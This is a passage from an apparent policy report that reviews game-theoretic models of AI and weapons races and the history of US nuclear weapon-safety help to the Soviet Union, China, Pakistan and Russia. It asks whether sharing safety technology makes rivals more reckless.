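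One possible reason for the difference is that a racing driver wins by taking risks, while a commuter who drives faster gets home only a few minutes earlier. States in an arms race are more like racing drivers. Like the crew of the fishing boat, Peltzman's pedestrians bear the risk without getting any of the protection.

But drivers can adjust their speed a little at a time, while a government often has to decide whether to field a weapon at all. A small safety improvement might therefore change nothing, or it might lead the government to field hundreds of weapons. Researchers have used game theory to work out when that would happen.

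### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and the team with the highest score for skill minus care wins. The more careful the winner is, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A team does best if it wins safely, less well if a rival wins safely, and worst if there is a disaster.

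More teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially if cutting corners affects the result more than skill does. The main assumption is that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, so a small lead is worth a large risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not examine what happens when someone makes safety easier to achieve.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examined this question in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper. In their model, two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can wait or use the technology now. A state at the second level can choose between the most powerful version it knows how to build and a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more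 likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe and always works.

Each state loses 1 in a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Both states would therefore rather lose the contest than suffer a disaster.

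One of the working paper's examples shows how a safety improvement can backfire. Two states are tied at the second level, and enmity is 0.3. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. The powerful version has only a 5% chance of failing harmlessly. In each period, each state has a 25% chance of reaching the safe third level.

Suppose first that the powerful version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. That risk deters both states, so they use the weaker version. If the first attempt fails harmlessly, the other state gets a turn, so the chance of a disaster in one period is 0.05 × 1.5, or 7.5%. About one time in seven, both attempts fail and neither state learns anything new, so they try again. That brings the total chance of a disaster to about 9%.

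Now suppose researchers cut the powerful version's risk from 25% to 15% and tell both states how. Both switch to the powerful version, and the total chance of a disaster rises to about 16%. The researchers would have to get the powerful version's risk down to about 8% before the world was safer than when they started.

If enmity is 0.6 instead of 0.3, both states use the powerful version from the beginning, since losing would hurt them more. The same improvement then lowers the total chance of a disaster from about 26% to 16%.

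So safety help does the most good when rivals are desperate enough to use the technology even if it is unsafe, and is most likely to backfire when they would otherwise hold back. This is uncomfortable for a government, because the rivals that are safest to help by this measure are the ones whose stronger weapons it has most reason to fear.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on the safety of a less powerful version of the technology, to encourage states to use it instead. For the drone, that might mean improving an unarmed model that only takes pictures.

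The reversal happens only if the states are already close to switching. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk from 50% to 40% in the first example, neither state would switch. Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements could backfire even when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues examined the same problem in an August 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, and built an online tool for trying out different assumptions. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the tool with a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many, but not all, AI systems safe with little loss of performance, and that researchers share with every relevant company and government. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research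 alone may not be enough, and that people also need to think strategically about how to deploy and govern it.

### When a state that is behind takes the gamble

The same model also suggests when a state will use a technology before it is safe. Two tied states that both wait for the third level each have an even chance of losing, so waiting costs each of them e/2 on average. A state that tries the weaker version now runs a risk of disaster, δ, and escapes the expected loss if the attempt doesn't fail harmlessly. If w is the chance that it doesn't, the state keeps waiting as long as

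δ ≥ w × e/2.

With a 1% risk of disaster, a 15% chance that the attempt has any effect, and enmity of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.75%, so both states wait. If enmity rises to 0.3, the right-hand side rises to 2.25%, and waiting no longer makes sense.

A state that is behind faces a harder choice, because it has only the version of the technology it understands least. If the rivalry is mild or that version rarely works, the state waits until it has caught up. If losing would be very damaging and the version has a fair chance of working, the state gambles on it. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

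This matters for sharing because help can bring the recipient level with the sharer as well as make a given weapon safer. In a bitter rivalry, catching up could dissuade a recipient that was about to gamble, since it could get the same performance more safely. In a milder rivalry, it could give a state that had been waiting a reason to start. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice to narrow or widen gaps. Reducing enmity is a safer choice in their model because it never makes a disaster more likely.

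### Sharing in return for restraint

Unlike the sharers discussed so far, the one in *The IAEA Solution* asks for something in return for its knowledge. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to build weapons.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, describes two states that can do AI research in each period. Research costs money, sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. A state that learns enough makes a breakthrough that brings it a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other.

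Under the proposed deal, the trailing state stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the deal ends and the race resumes. The leader gets the breakthrough, the other state gets useful technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

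In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the other state thinks it can still win and keeps racing. If the gap is three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

The payoffs explain why the leader ever agrees to share. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if they share it, so the leader gives up 0.45 per period for each discovery it shares. In return it avoids the other state's accidents, which would reduce its payoff by 0.25 per period on average, and the risk of losing the race, which would reduce it by 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share whatever the size of the gap, so a race with higher stakes can be easier to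 stop.

Sharing knowledge with a rival can keep it out of the race when paying it to stay out would fail. While the payments continue, the leader pulls further ahead, until it no longer needs to pay. The rival can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the rival close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. In some cases, the sharing deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the rival is doing secret research.

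Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them. But they also cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies found that joining the treaty made countries less likely to do so.

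In their model, Stafford and Trager avoid the problem of risk compensation by assuming that the recipient can use shared knowledge without any risk of an accident, because the leader has already made the mistakes and learned from them. That may be true of a reactor design, but a drone that the leader tested in local fog, with its own cameras and crews, could still fail in the recipient's hands. The deal also needs a clear line between what the leader shares and what the recipient gives up. The two are hard to separate if the leader is sharing a way to test target classifiers and wants the recipient to stop building armed drones.

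### What rivals learn about each other

When rivals exchange test standards or accident reports, each side also learns how advanced the other is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In its model, states choose between safety and performance as they introduce a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. They may know neither side's capabilities, only their own, or both sides'.

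When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut back drastically on safety to get ahead if they are close. Overall, the race is less risky when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, unless a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that more information increased the danger. In their model the team with the highest score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible, so the two results may be compatible. For military AI, the effect of sharing information could depend on the system. A slightly better logistics program is unlikely to decide a war, so rivals could share information about it fairly safely. A system that finds an opponent's hidden missiles might be decisive, and learning that a rival nearly has one could prompt the other side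 to rush.

### Helping the less careful side

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that a government does not always do the most good by helping whichever side takes safety more seriously. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. An outsider, such as a government or a chip supplier, can make computing power cheaper for every developer or only one.

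Making it cheaper for everyone has an uncertain effect because developers then spend more on performance as well as safety. Jensen and colleagues write the odds of avoiding a disaster as

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)<sup>α</sup> × (performance)<sup>−θ</sup>,

where A is how productive safety work is, α is how quickly it pays off and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Performance itself grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, safety changes by a factor of 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 2, the factor is about 0.71, so odds of 20 to 1 against a disaster fall to about 14 to 1. With θ at 0.5, they improve to about 24 to 1.

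When the outsider helps only one developer, the result depends partly on how carelessness is defined. Suppose two developers are alike, except that one believes a disaster would harm it less. In many of the settings Jensen and colleagues tried, helping this less careful developer made a disaster less likely than giving the same help to its rival. The careless developer responds more strongly to competition, so it gives up safety to keep up when its rival gets the help. With the help itself, it can pursue both speed and safety, and its careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

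Carelessness can also mean believing that safety is easy. If one developer is much more complacent than the other, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more cautious developer is better. If the difference is smaller, helping the more complacent one can be better. These conclusions come from solving the model for many combinations of values, not from a general proof.

Jensen and colleagues describe a government outside the race, which wants the race to be safe and doesn't mind who wins. A state that helps a rival is competing in the race, though, and may lose if its help puts the rival ahead. It may also feel pressure to cut corners itself.

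In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996), the helper is the United States, which has a stake in the result. When another country is acquiring nuclear weapons, the United States can condemn it, attack it or help it make its arsenal safe. Condemning it means continuing to deny it sensitive materials in the hope that it gives up the weapons, but a country that defies this pressure is then more likely to build an unsafe arsenal. Helping addresses the danger of accidents but requires the United States to accept that the country has the weapons.

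Feaver and Niou argue that the right choice depends on how strongly the United States opposes any spread of nuclear weapons, on the other country's size, friendliness and tolerance for risk, and on how far its programme has advanced. They distinguish four stages: no weapons built, weapons built but not deployed, deployment under way, and deployment complete. This distinction resembles the break-even condition, because help given before deployment could lead to new deployments, as American officials feared when they worried about Pakistan's readiness, while help given after full deployment has less left to encourage.

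The hardest case is a small enemy such as North Korea. The United States wants North Korea never to deploy its weapons, while North Korea wants to avoid ever being attacked, and each tries to influence what the other expects. An offer of safety help could undermine the American effort by signalling that the United States has already accepted the weapons.

### People in a simulated AI race

Few researchers have tested whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as competing technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe. The race lasted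 at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

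Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

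Players who fell behind also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one statistical model (p = 0.048). In a second model, which left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). The effect disappeared among players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, so another experiment is needed to confirm the effect.

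Contrary to the paper's prediction, cutting the maximum danger from 90% to 60% did not make people noticeably more reckless, which counts against a strong risk compensation effect. The group with a 10% maximum behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they were more or less reckless. Another limitation is that the players were members of the public acting alone for small sums, and their accidents hurt nobody else.

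### Competing AI companies

Recent theory has focused on companies. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the companies get through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%.

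More safety work reduces the risk much less in this model. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan's starting figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger, but the result shows how competition can offset much of the benefit of safety work.

Gan also finds that companies would slow down if each published its capability discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan concedes that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. States are unlikely to publish their weapons discoveries immediately.

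Another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, bears more directly on whether safety encourages racing. According to Gan's summary, two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the danger of a disaster, and they can race forever only when that danger is low. A safety improvement could therefore start a race that fear had prevented, much as it led the two states in Stafford and colleagues' model to use the more powerful version of their technology.

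### Nobody has measured the response

None of these models estimates n₁/n₀, the ratio that determines whether help reduces accidents. They show that a rival could respond enough to cancel the benefit, but not how strongly the Chinese or Russian military would respond. Enmity has no unit, so nobody can measure whether a real rivalry is at 0.3, where the safety improvement in the first example backfired, or at 0.6, where it worked. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although the general who wants the drone and the official who must approve it may react differently to the same test results.

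They also mostly treat safety as one quantity. But a rule that sends a drone home when it loses contact should increase n less than a fog simulation that prevents the same number of accidents. The rule could still increase n a little if the commander had been worried about losing contact.

A government that shares safety fixes with a rival could start by measuring how its own forces respond to them. After engineers fix a fault in one type of drone, it could track how many of those drones its units request, how often they fly them and how close they fly them to other countries' forces, then compare those figures with the figures for a similar type that wasn't fixed. A rival might respond differently, but if a fix led the government's own commanders to fly five times as often, it would have little reason to expect the rival's commanders to be more cautious.

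## What happened when nuclear powers shared weapon-safety technology

The closest record of how real rivals respond to safety help comes from nuclear weapons. Between the early 1960s and 2007, the United States considered helping the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia protect their nuclear weapons against accidents and unauthorized use. It helped in some cases and refused in others. *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares all four.

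### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents the crew guarding a nuclear weapon from arming it until someone higher up sends a code. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, says a PAL should stop enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or come under pressure, and America's allies. PALs were originally meant for the allies, because some of them had American bombs on their soil under joint arrangements and Washington wanted to be the only one to decide whether to use them. In June 1962, Washington ordered PALs to be installed.

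The earliest type of nuclear weapon lock was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. A thief who tried one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours. Later types had six-digit codes and locked up after a limited number of wrong attempts. A thief allowed ten attempts would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. The most advanced type on the website's list has a 12-digit code, and trying every combination at the same speed would take more than 300,000 years.

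A thief might also ignore the lock, open the weapon and wire up the detonators directly. Designers therefore had to make the lock hard to bypass as well as its code hard to guess. Bellovin quotes one who compared bypassing a PAL to removing tonsils from the wrong end. Separate sensors also block detonation until they have registered the free fall, acceleration, temperature and pressure of a real delivery in the right order, so a stolen bomb on the back of a truck would not meet the conditions.

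An engineer can explain a four-digit switch to a stranger in a few minutes, but only people who know a particular warhead well can design a lock that nobody can bypass without wrecking the warhead. Most of Ding's argument depends on this difference.

Supporters of AI cooperation cite the PAL because a lock adds nothing to a weapon's power and because the United States told the Soviet Union about it within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis. If those two governments could do that in 1962, they argue, today's rivals should be able to do something similar.

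### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet Union never put its missile forces on full alert. Kennedy's officials thought this was partly because Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their own command and control. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), a paper by four American officers at Harvard, quotes the scholar Dan Caldwell on what the administration did next.

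On 19 December 1962 John McNaughton, an assistant to Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, described the PAL in general terms in a speech at the University of Michigan. The following year, American scientists reportedly explained it to Soviet scientists in Dubrovnik, at a meeting of Pugwash, a network of scientists and public figures who talk across political divides. Nobody handed over a device or visited a weapons site. Caldwell's account supports only the claim that the Americans explained the PAL in general terms, although writers on AI sometimes say they gave Moscow the basic designs.

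The administration feared that someone in the Soviet forces might use a weapon without orders, and it wanted the civilian government in Moscow to have central control. Better locks also carried a risk. If administration officials were right that poor control had helped keep Soviet missiles off full alert in October 1962, better locks would make a full alert easier to order in the next crisis.

In 1965, a presidential committee recommended that the United States consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices. During the talks that led to a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, American negotiators were ready to tell their Soviet counterparts more about PALs, but the Soviet side did not take up the subject.

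The Soviet Union eventually put PALs on its shorter-range nuclear weapons and similar locks on its strategic ones. In the 1980s Marshal Tolubko, who commanded its strategic rocket forces, acknowledged in print that Soviet missile systems had such functions and that the Soviets had received the early American information. That doesn't show that the information led them to install the locks, and Frketic and colleagues leave the question open. Leaders who worried about their own generals had good reason to want locks anyway.

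### China, 1990–99

Unlike the Soviet Union, China wanted American help with PALs. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, brought home the request in 1982 after visiting the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, according to Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and arranged much of the later contact with China (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*).

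Ding's case begins in 1990, when five American visitors toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. In February 1994, Chinese weapons scientists and a general visited Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy refused their request to see the Nevada test site. Hecker went to China twice that year.

The Americans concluded from these visits that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable, meaning that they would explode when they should. Safety depended on careful handling. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe. A one-point safe warhead produces no significant nuclear explosion if the explosive around its nuclear core goes off by accident at any single point. The Chinese warheads also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. Hecker's hosts were particularly interested in working on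 built-in weapon safety and security, and he recommended this work to Washington.

Most officials in Washington were more worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the new "lab-to-lab" programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, the methods for guarding and measuring nuclear material to prevent losses. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Its most important event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where American and Chinese specialists showed how to combine these methods into one system. Ding argues that China received basic protections in this period but not complex ones such as PALs.

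In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and colleagues suggested that China might already have received help with PALs from another supplier, Russia. Hecker has since found signs that Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020.

### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of one. Permissive action links (PALs) were an obvious form of help, but lawyers objected because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping any other state "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons".

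Whether the treaty allows states to share locks depends largely on what "control" means, because a lock is a means of control. Stephen Miller, a Harvard specialist whom Frketic and colleagues quote, thought that giving a new nuclear state weapons technology would breach the treaty even if the only motive was safety. Frketic and colleagues disagree, arguing that the treaty's drafters wanted to stop states from gaining the power to use nuclear weapons, and that a lock on an existing weapon only prevents its use.

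Officials also feared that helping Pakistan with locks could make it feel safe enough to keep complete weapons ready to fire. Observers generally believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made an unauthorized launch difficult. The Kennedy administration had accepted much the same risk with the Soviet Union, whose weapons were already in service.

Pakistan had its own reason to hesitate, because an American lock might contain a backdoor that could disable the weapon or reveal its location. In a war with India or the United States, an American command might then disable Pakistan's arsenal.

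The United States and Pakistan settled for help that did not involve the weapons themselves. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, providing equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had not shared permissive action links (PALs), the code locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Pakistani officials said they had developed their own code locks.

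### Russia, 1994–2007

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons but could barely pay its guards and scientists. The United States feared theft and neglect, and Congress paid for large programmes to deal with both. In December 1994 the two governments also signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let their weapons specialists share unclassified technical information on keeping warheads safe. The US-Russian case is the only one of Ding's cases in which the two sides worked together for years on the safety of warheads themselves.

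Both sides risked giving away how their warheads worked. But American and Russian weapons scientists had known each other for more than two years before the agreement was signed. Hecker first visited the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos in 1992, and the laboratories first worked together on open scientific problems such as fusion research. He calls basic science the best place to start building trust. The two sides also met as equals, since the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. China had carried out about 45, so it had more to learn from an exchange than it could contribute.

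### Why some devices travel and others don't

Ding's explanation starts with the complexity of the technology. A country can share a simple device by describing the idea in a speech or at a conference, which reveals almost nothing about its own weapons. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block the arming circuit, for example, they could build one without American help.

Using a complex device also takes tacit knowledge. An American engineer who has fitted locks inside warheads knows which wires a thief would go for and which tests give misleading results. To pass this on, the engineer has to discuss how real warheads are built, and the recipient's engineers have to say enough about their own for the advice to be useful. Each side then learns something it could use to attack the other's weapons. According to Ding, specialists take this risk only if they already trust each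 other from earlier, less sensitive work.

The same reasoning applies to backdoors. A recipient that builds its own lock from a general idea doesn't have to worry that the country that supplied the idea has planted one. If it accepts a finished device instead, it has to search for hidden functions, which are harder to find in a more complicated device.

| Recipient | What was at issue | Earlier contact between weapons specialists | Relations with Washington | What passed |
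|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early PALs | Very little | Hostile | A general explanation |
| China, 1990–99 | PALs, safer warheads, protection of nuclear material | Visits, but little joint work | Improving, with fears of spying | Help with protecting material |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | PALs, guarding of sites | Little | Poor, then close after 2001 | Guarding equipment, but no PALs |
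| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety | Joint research from 1992 | Good, then worsening | Technical exchange on warhead safety |

The Chinese case supports Ding's argument. McNaughton had publicly described the PAL 20 years before Agnew brought back China's request, so the refusal cannot have kept the basic idea from China, which presumably wanted the engineering.

### Other explanations

Friendly relations alone don't explain which countries the United States helped. It explained the technology to the Soviet Union at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, but refused Pakistan PALs when Pakistan was its partner against al-Qaeda. Politics better explains the exchange with Russia. Russian scientists had built up trust, but in the same few years their government was also weak, short of money and on good terms with Washington. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the exchange depended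 on trust, Russia's need for money or good relations between the governments.

Legal restrictions are a stronger alternative explanation. American law has restricted the transfer of nuclear weapons information since 1946, and amendments in the 1950s relaxed it mainly for allies. Handing over a design might break this law, but giving a general speech would not. The law could therefore have produced the same pattern that Ding's theory predicts, in which simple ideas are shared and complex ones are not.

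But officials did not always follow the law closely. The treaty's ban on assistance is meant to keep non-nuclear states from getting weapons, and it counts China as a nuclear power, as Frketic and colleagues note. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but it is hard to see how teaching China to lock its own warheads would do that. Officials seem to have refused in 1982 mainly out of caution and cited the law as their reason. Frketic and colleagues reviewed the law and concluded that nothing in it absolutely ruled out safety assistance, and that politics, policy and money were the harder obstacles.

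Motives for sharing also varied. The Americans wanted to see inside China's secretive programme. Agnew brought rock samples back from Lop Nur for analysis at Los Alamos, and three of the five visitors in 1990 were associated with American intelligence work. Information from the visits about the geology and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests, according to a history of nuclear diplomacy by Yanliang Pan in The Foreign Service Journal. A government that wants to see inside a rival's programme will favour help that involves site visits, whether the technology is simple or complex.

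Four cases are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, especially when the same country does the sharing in all of them. The theory also doesn't account for what recipients want. Frketic and colleagues report strong evidence that the United States demonstrated PALs to Britain, with which it shared nuclear secrets freely, and that Britain chose not to adopt them. Britain preferred its own arrangements even though trust was high and the technology was available.

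It is even harder to judge whether the help worked. Frketic and colleagues count past assistance as a success because no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authorization. But that record includes Chinese and Pakistani weapons, which do not have American PALs. Luck also played a part. When an American bomber crashed in North Carolina, five of the six devices needed for a nuclear explosion were triggered.

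### How laboratory work with China ended

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine-launched warhead. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate American help with Chinese rocket launches, and that October the committee widened its inquiry to spying at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. It concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

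In March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later, the government announced it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker, who has no sympathy for what he calls Lee's "egregious security violations", says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

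The American government and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, but it was China's weapons establishment that formally suspended direct work with the American laboratories, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). The Cox Committee had accused China of using the programme to gather intelligence. The committee's report also humiliated China's weapons scientists, because the Chinese public believed they had copied their greatest achievements. Some told Hecker that even their family and friends seemed to believe it.

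This wounded pride still mattered five years later, when both sides wanted to start again. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of China's nuclear weapons research and production, asked for a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 but could get agreement only to "legal", not to "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration put both statements in writing, and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

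The United States and China continued to work together on safety that did not involve weapons. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, their specialists improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two countries later set up a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Hecker believes that some of these improvements reached China's weapons sites through its civilian institutes, but says he doesn't know how much, because the Americans had lost their direct contacts there.

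### Did China's weapons programme depend on American secrets?

In his history, Hecker says that China's nuclear weapons programme rested mainly on Chinese work, rather than on imitation and theft as many Americans believe. He accepts that intelligence helped. But China exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help and long before Chinese scientists began visiting American laboratories.

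In April 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reported findings to the director of central intelligence that give some support to both sides. It found that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on several modern American weapons. This had probably sped up parts of China's programme by showing which approaches were worth pursuing. The panel also judged that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts for safety and for command and control, but Congress ignored this advice. Hecker says that there is still too little public information to show how much the stolen material helped.

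Hecker is well informed but not neutral. He proposed the laboratory programme, ran Los Alamos when its secrets were supposedly leaking, and has visited China about 40 times, so he has reasons to remember the contacts as useful and harmless. But few Americans saw as much of the Chinese programme from the inside, and his account includes details that don't help his case.

Opponents of sharing should be interested in Hecker's claim that China cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular secrets, because facts about a weapon go out of date while knowing how to do research can last forever. Scientists who trained in the West returned to China with methods of assurance. They had learned how to check computer codes, tie experiments to those codes and run experiments with more discipline. China now uses such computer models and experiments to stay confident in its warheads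 without nuclear tests.

In this case, tacit knowledge helped a rival's weapons work, much as opponents of sharing AI test methods would predict. But Hecker traces that knowledge to people who had studied and worked at American universities and other institutions, not to the joint work on guarding nuclear material. Washington's limits on the laboratory programme did nothing to stop the transfer, and because of them the United States lost insight into the Chinese weapons programme and the chance to discuss warhead safety.

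Hecker's trips also showed that some contacts build little trust. In October 1994 his hosts told him they needed a few more nuclear tests, which they said were for safety improvements. He learned only later that they had carried out a test at Lop Nur that week.

### Where contact stands in 2026

According to Pan, civilian nuclear cooperation was cut most sharply in 2018, when the United States heavily restricted nuclear exports to China because of technology theft and possible military use. The pandemic also interrupted unofficial work. Stanford University had run workshops with Chinese nuclear experts since 2014, on subjects such as dirty bombs and North Korea, but they paused in early 2020.

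The Stanford workshops had avoided the worry about leaking technology because neither side needed to show the other any hardware. Brandt and Hecker write that China could by then build whatever security systems it wanted, so the experts concentrated on which threats to prepare for and what a good system would have to do.

Hecker describes military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters in 2026 as "essentially nonexistent". A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker says it reminds him of the Cox Report. Simon Thorpe writes in a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, that official channels on nuclear security are down.

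Experts still meet for unofficial talks. On 28 and 29 July, NTI and two Chinese organisations held a Track II dialogue at the training centre near Beijing, which the two governments opened together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026). One of the dialogue's three themes was AI in nuclear security, including systems that detect intruders. Participants identified opportunities for their governments to cooperate, but nothing obliges either government to act on them.

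### Where the comparison with AI fails

The coded switches known as PALs make a weapon safer without making it more effective, whereas much AI assurance, like the fog test, makes a weapon both safer and more effective. So even if a government was right to tell Moscow about PALs, it could also be right to keep the fog test secret.

The two technologies also prevent different accidents. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that "allow the authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use" of nuclear weapons. These measures would not stop an authorized drone from mistaking a bus for a tank.

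A lock is also easier to verify than an AI system. Engineers can try all 10,000 combinations on a four-digit switch and confirm that only one opens it, but they have no equally complete test for a classifier. Advice on assuring AI is therefore less likely to fit into a speech. By Ding's reasoning, it belongs with the complex devices, which specialists share only when they already trust each other.

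The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons in service when McNaughton spoke, so the locks could not have persuaded it to deploy them. Many AI weapons are still in development, and help with safety may lead an army to field weapons it otherwise would not. Feaver and Niou also stress this difference in their model.

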